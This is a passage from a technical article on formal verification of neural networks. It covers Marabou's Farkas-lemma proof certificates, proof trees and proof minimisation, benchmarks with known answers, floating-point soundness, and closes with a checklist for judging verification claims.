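- If the output missed the condition by at most 0.0001, the SAT answer still earned full points, but it did not count against tools that had answered UNSAT.

This rule protects correct proofs, but it also rewards some wrong SAT answers. At the threshold of 2.0000005, a tool that returned (1, 0) and one that answered UNSAT would both receive 10 points. The rule is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but someone who needs to know whether a property holds should use the exact check and treat near misses as unresolved.

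The fixed software makes the checks easier to repeat, but the replay is still a floating-point calculation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in another environment.

### A certificate for one leaf

Marabou can support an UNSAT answer with a certificate based on the Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues adapted the lemma to neural networks and added it to Marabou.

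The lemma applies to the leaves of the search tree, where the linear constraints alone have no solution. Take the leaf of the query y ≥ 2.5 where both ReLUs are active. There, y equals 2·x1, or

y − 2·x1 = 0.

But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5 and can't be zero.

Marabou gives a weight to each of its original equations so that a program can check this argument. It introduces the variables a1 and a2 during preprocessing to measure the difference between each ReLU's output and input.

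| Equation | Weight |
|---|---|
| x1 + x2 − b1 = 0 | 1 |
| x1 − x2 − b2 = 0 | 1 |
| f1 + f2 − y = 0 | 1 |
| f1 − b1 − a1 = 0 | −1 |
| f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 | −1 |

Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives

2·x1 − y + a1 + a2 = 0.

A checker computes the largest possible value of the left side by using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative coefficient. Since a1 and a2 are at most 0 when both ReLUs are active, the largest value is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The left side can't reach zero, so the leaf contains no solution.

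In general, let c1, …, cn be the coefficients after the addition, and let l and u be the bounds of the variables. The weights prove that the leaf is UNSAT if

(the sum of ci·ui over all positive ci) + (the sum of ci·li over all negative ci) < 0.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution. Finding them takes a linear programming solver, but a checker can confirm them with only multiplication, addition and one comparison.

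A slightly wrong weight can't produce a false proof if the checker calculates exactly, because any weighted sum of true equations is also true. Suppose rounding changed the fourth weight from −1 to −0.999. The variables f1 and b1 would no longer cancel completely, but the left side would still be at most −0.498, so the certificate would remain valid. With a larger error, the upper bound on the left side might no longer be negative, in which case the checker would reject the certificate.

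Marabou collects the weights while it solves the query. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that Marabou keeps two lists of weights for every variable, one to justify its current upper bound and one to justify its current lower bound. Marabou updates these lists whenever the simplex method tightens a bound. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, Marabou can use these weights to prove the contradiction.

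### The proof tree

A certificate for the whole query needs a proof for every leaf. Marabou arranges these in a proof tree that matches its search tree. The weights below follow the order of the equations in the table:

```
y >= 2.5             lemmas: f1 <= 2 and f2 <= 2
|
+-- f1 inactive      weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
|
+-- f1 active
    |
    +-- f2 inactive  weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
    |
    +-- f2 active    weights (1, 1, 1, -1, -1)
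```

The first two leaves need only the equation f1 + f2 − y = 0. In each of them, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 2, so the left side is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.

This argument relies on the bounds f1 ≤ 2 and f2 ≤ 2, which don't follow from the linear equations alone. Marabou records such bounds as lemmas. For f1, the first equation and the input limits imply b1 ≤ 2. By a separate rule, a ReLU whose input is at most 2 also has an output of at most 2, so f1 ≤ 2. Each lemma includes the weights that prove its starting bound, here b1 ≤ 2.

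The checker goes through the tree and confirms three things:

1. Every split covers both phases of a ReLU.
2. Every lemma follows from bounds that are already available.
3. The weights at every leaf lead to a contradiction.

If one leaf fails, the certificate doesn't prove the query UNSAT, because that leaf could still contain a counterexample.

### Certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues found that producing certificates increased the time needed to solve ACAS Xu queries by only 5.7% on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query.

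Wu and colleagues report 1.46 million leaves for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou's own checker certified over 99.99% of them. The average is about 13,000 leaves per query, so the certificate for a small network can be far too long for a person to read, although each leaf is simple.

The remaining 67 queries aren't necessarily failures, because SAT answers don't need certificates. If the 180 queries check the four standard properties on all 45 networks, at least 35 of the queries are SAT according to the original Reluplex results.

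Marabou's proof mode excludes parallel solving and symbolic bound tightening. This causes a larger slowdown that the 5.7% may not include, and a query that the full version solves quickly may time out when the user asks for a certificate. A sensible approach is to solve every query with the fastest settings first, then run the UNSAT ones again in proof mode.

### Who checks the checker

With a certificate, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. A checker is much simpler, but it can also contain bugs. Marabou's built-in checker is part of the same C++ program as the solver, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that it also uses floating-point arithmetic. This checker can catch many errors in the search, but it isn't independent of the solver.

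A stronger option is a checker that has been mathematically proved correct. Researchers have written one in Imandra, a functional programming language with tools for proving properties of programs, and used it on proofs from Marabou. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that a formally verified, precise checker was still under development. Exact arithmetic would remove the risk that the checker accepts a leaf because of a rounding error.

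Even a perfect checker can't show that the equations describe the right network. If Marabou misreads a layer in the ONNX file, it may produce a valid certificate for a different network. Comparing Marabou's outputs with those of ONNX Runtime, as Marabou's example script does, can reveal such an error. Checking the certificate also won't reveal wrong normalisation or a reversed inequality in the query.

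### Making the proofs smaller

Large certificates use a lot of memory and take longer to check. Marabou's certificates are large partly because it stores lemmas as soon as it derives them, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the unnecessary lemmas.

Whenever Marabou finishes a leaf, their method checks which bounds the leaf's proof uses and keeps only the lemmas behind those bounds. It then does the same for those lemmas, since they may depend on earlier ones. In the example, the leaf with both ReLUs active uses no lemmas. The leaf with f1 inactive uses f2 ≤ 2, and the leaf with f2 inactive uses f1 ≤ 2. If Marabou had also derived f1 ≥ 0.5, the method would delete it, because none of the three leaves uses it. PICID uses a similar analysis to find the reasons for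 a conflict.

A further step is to look for lemmas that a proof uses but doesn't need. Suppose a lemma lowers a bound from 2 to 1.8, and this changes the sum at a leaf from −0.5 to −0.7. The sum is already negative with the looser bound, which is enough for a contradiction, so the proof doesn't depend on the lemma.

The best version of the method reduced the average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and the checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to Marabou's running time. The method doesn't remove any leaves, so a proof still grows exponentially when the search needs exponentially many case splits.

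### Proving a simpler network instead

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) try to avoid large search trees by replacing the network with a smaller one. The smaller network produces ranges of outputs, which must contain every output of the original, so if the smaller network can't violate the property, the original can't either.

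The method uses CORA to merge neurons with similar bounds and replace them with an interval that contains their combined effect. In the example, f1 and f2 both lie between 0 and 2. Merging them leaves a network without ReLUs, in which y is only known to lie between 0 and 4. This gives a short proof that rules out y ≥ 4.5. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the simplified network allows outputs that the real one can't produce, so the method has to restore some detail and try again.

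The final certificate has two parts. One proves that the simplified network can't violate the property, and Marabou can already produce this part. The other proves that the simplified network covers the original. The method generates both parts only after a verifier returns UNSAT for the simplified network, so it doesn't waste time on proofs for failed attempts.

Elboher and colleagues describe the method as work in progress and leave its evaluation for later. It should produce smaller proofs when a rough simplification is enough, but no one has yet measured how often that happens.

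NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite this method, the original Marabou method and the abstraction-based one as research that could eventually let the competition require a proof for every UNSAT answer.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

When a verdict has no certificate, the best evidence for it is the verifier's record on queries with known answers. One source of such queries is SoundnessBench, which has planted counterexamples. Every query in the 2025 competition version was SAT, so an UNSAT answer probably meant that the verifier had a bug. The 2026 version had 60 queries about a simple feedforward network and a residual network. NeuralSAT's eight wrong answers on it are a reason to check its verdicts carefully, although some of them may not be false proofs.

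SAT ReLU tests both verdicts. Edoardo Manino, who created it, generated 50 Boolean formulas with a solution and 50 without one, and translated each into a ReLU network. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The first output is at least 1 if the input solves the formula. The second output is positive if any input value is not exactly 0 or 1. The query therefore asks for

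first output ≥ 1 and second output ≤ 0.

Any solution must be a corner of the input box. Random sampling is very unlikely to hit a corner exactly, so a tool that treats a failed search as proof would probably return false UNSAT answers.

These tests found no fault in many tools, but that doesn't prove the tools sound. Both benchmarks use simple layers and ReLUs, so they can't reveal a bug in how a verifier handles softmax, for example. They would probably have missed Marabou's 2023 problem with vision transformers.

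A user can create similar tests for any network, whatever its layer types. In the small example, the input (0.6, 0.2) gives y = 1.2, so the query y ≥ 1.19 on the original box must be SAT, and a verifier that returns UNSAT is wrong. The solutions may be easy to find, but raising the threshold can make them harder to find. Narrowing the input box around the known point makes the test quicker to run.

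Another test is to compare a verifier's bounds with actual values inside the network. The input (1, 1) makes b1 equal to 2, so a verifier that reports b1 ≤ 1.9 for the whole box has a bug. This test can expose a bad bound even when the final verdict is correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the ACT framework uses this kind of comparison to look for unsound results.

A second verifier also helps, but only if it doesn't share the code that might be wrong. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both use the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds, so a bug in that library could lead both to the same false proof. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and Marabou would be stronger evidence because most of their code is different. But if both read the same faulty ONNX file, they would both be checking the wrong network.

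### Proofs about real numbers and floating-point networks

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so a property that holds for the function can fail for the program that computes it.

This can happen even in the small example network. If x2 is 1 and x1 is between 0.000000001 and 1, then in real arithmetic y equals 1 + x1, which is always greater than 1. But when x1 is 0.000000002, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both x1 + x2 and the final output to exactly 1. The query y ≤ 1 is therefore UNSAT over the real numbers, although the deployed network has a counterexample.

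Rounding errors in the verifier can make a bound slightly too tight, which can lead to a false proof even about the real-valued network. An exact proof checker protects against these errors but not against rounding in the deployed network.

Rounding errors matter most when the margin is small or when someone might exploit them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues warn that attackers could use numerical problems to undermine a verifier's soundness. A company that receives a network from an outside supplier therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one that trained the network itself.

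One solution is to prove the property with enough margin to cover the rounding error. In the small network, 32-bit rounding can change y by at most about 0.00000024. Since the true maximum is 2, the proof that y stays below 2.5 also holds for the deployed network. In a large network, errors from many operations can build up, and it is harder to find a reliable limit on the total. Measuring the error on test inputs gives an estimate of this limit but doesn't guarantee it.

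A verifier can also account for rounding in its calculations. PyRAT's developers claim that it maintains floating-point soundness on a CPU. They don't claim this for GPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its competition results. α,β-CROWN can use 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which makes its rounding errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

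For small networks, a bit-precise SMT encoding is another option, but a proof for one processor or runtime may not hold on another that adds numbers in a different order. The numeric types in VNN-LIB 2.0 let a user ask for a floating-point verdict, but a solver still needs a method that can provide one.

For most applications, a proof with a comfortable margin is probably the most practical choice. Bit-precise verification makes more sense for a small network in a critical system, especially if its outputs can come very close to a limit.

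### A checklist for judging a verification claim

1. Read the actual query. Check the input range, the units and whether the output condition describes a violation. Run the query without the output condition to make sure that the input range isn't empty.

2. Confirm that the model file is the deployed one. Compare its outputs with those of the deployed software, including any normalisation. The claim should identify the model file, the solver version and its settings, and, as Roy and colleagues recommend, the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB.

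3. Ask for all the results. If someone says that a tool "verified 900 properties", find out how many were UNSAT, how many were SAT, and how many others ended in a timeout, an error or "unknown".

4. Replay every counterexample in the software that will run the network. Check the input limits as well as the output, and record how far the output is past the threshold.

5. For an UNSAT answer, ask whether there is a certificate and what checked it. An independent checker with exact arithmetic is better than one built into the solver. A single unchecked leaf leaves the proof incomplete.

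6. If there is no certificate, run a second verifier that computes its bounds with different code. Test both on queries with known answers that use the same types of layers as the real network.

7. Find out whether the result is about real or floating-point arithmetic. If it is about real numbers, compare the margin with the possible rounding error.

8. Compare the claim with what the query covers. A proof about one network and one range of inputs doesn't show that a whole vehicle or medical device is safe.
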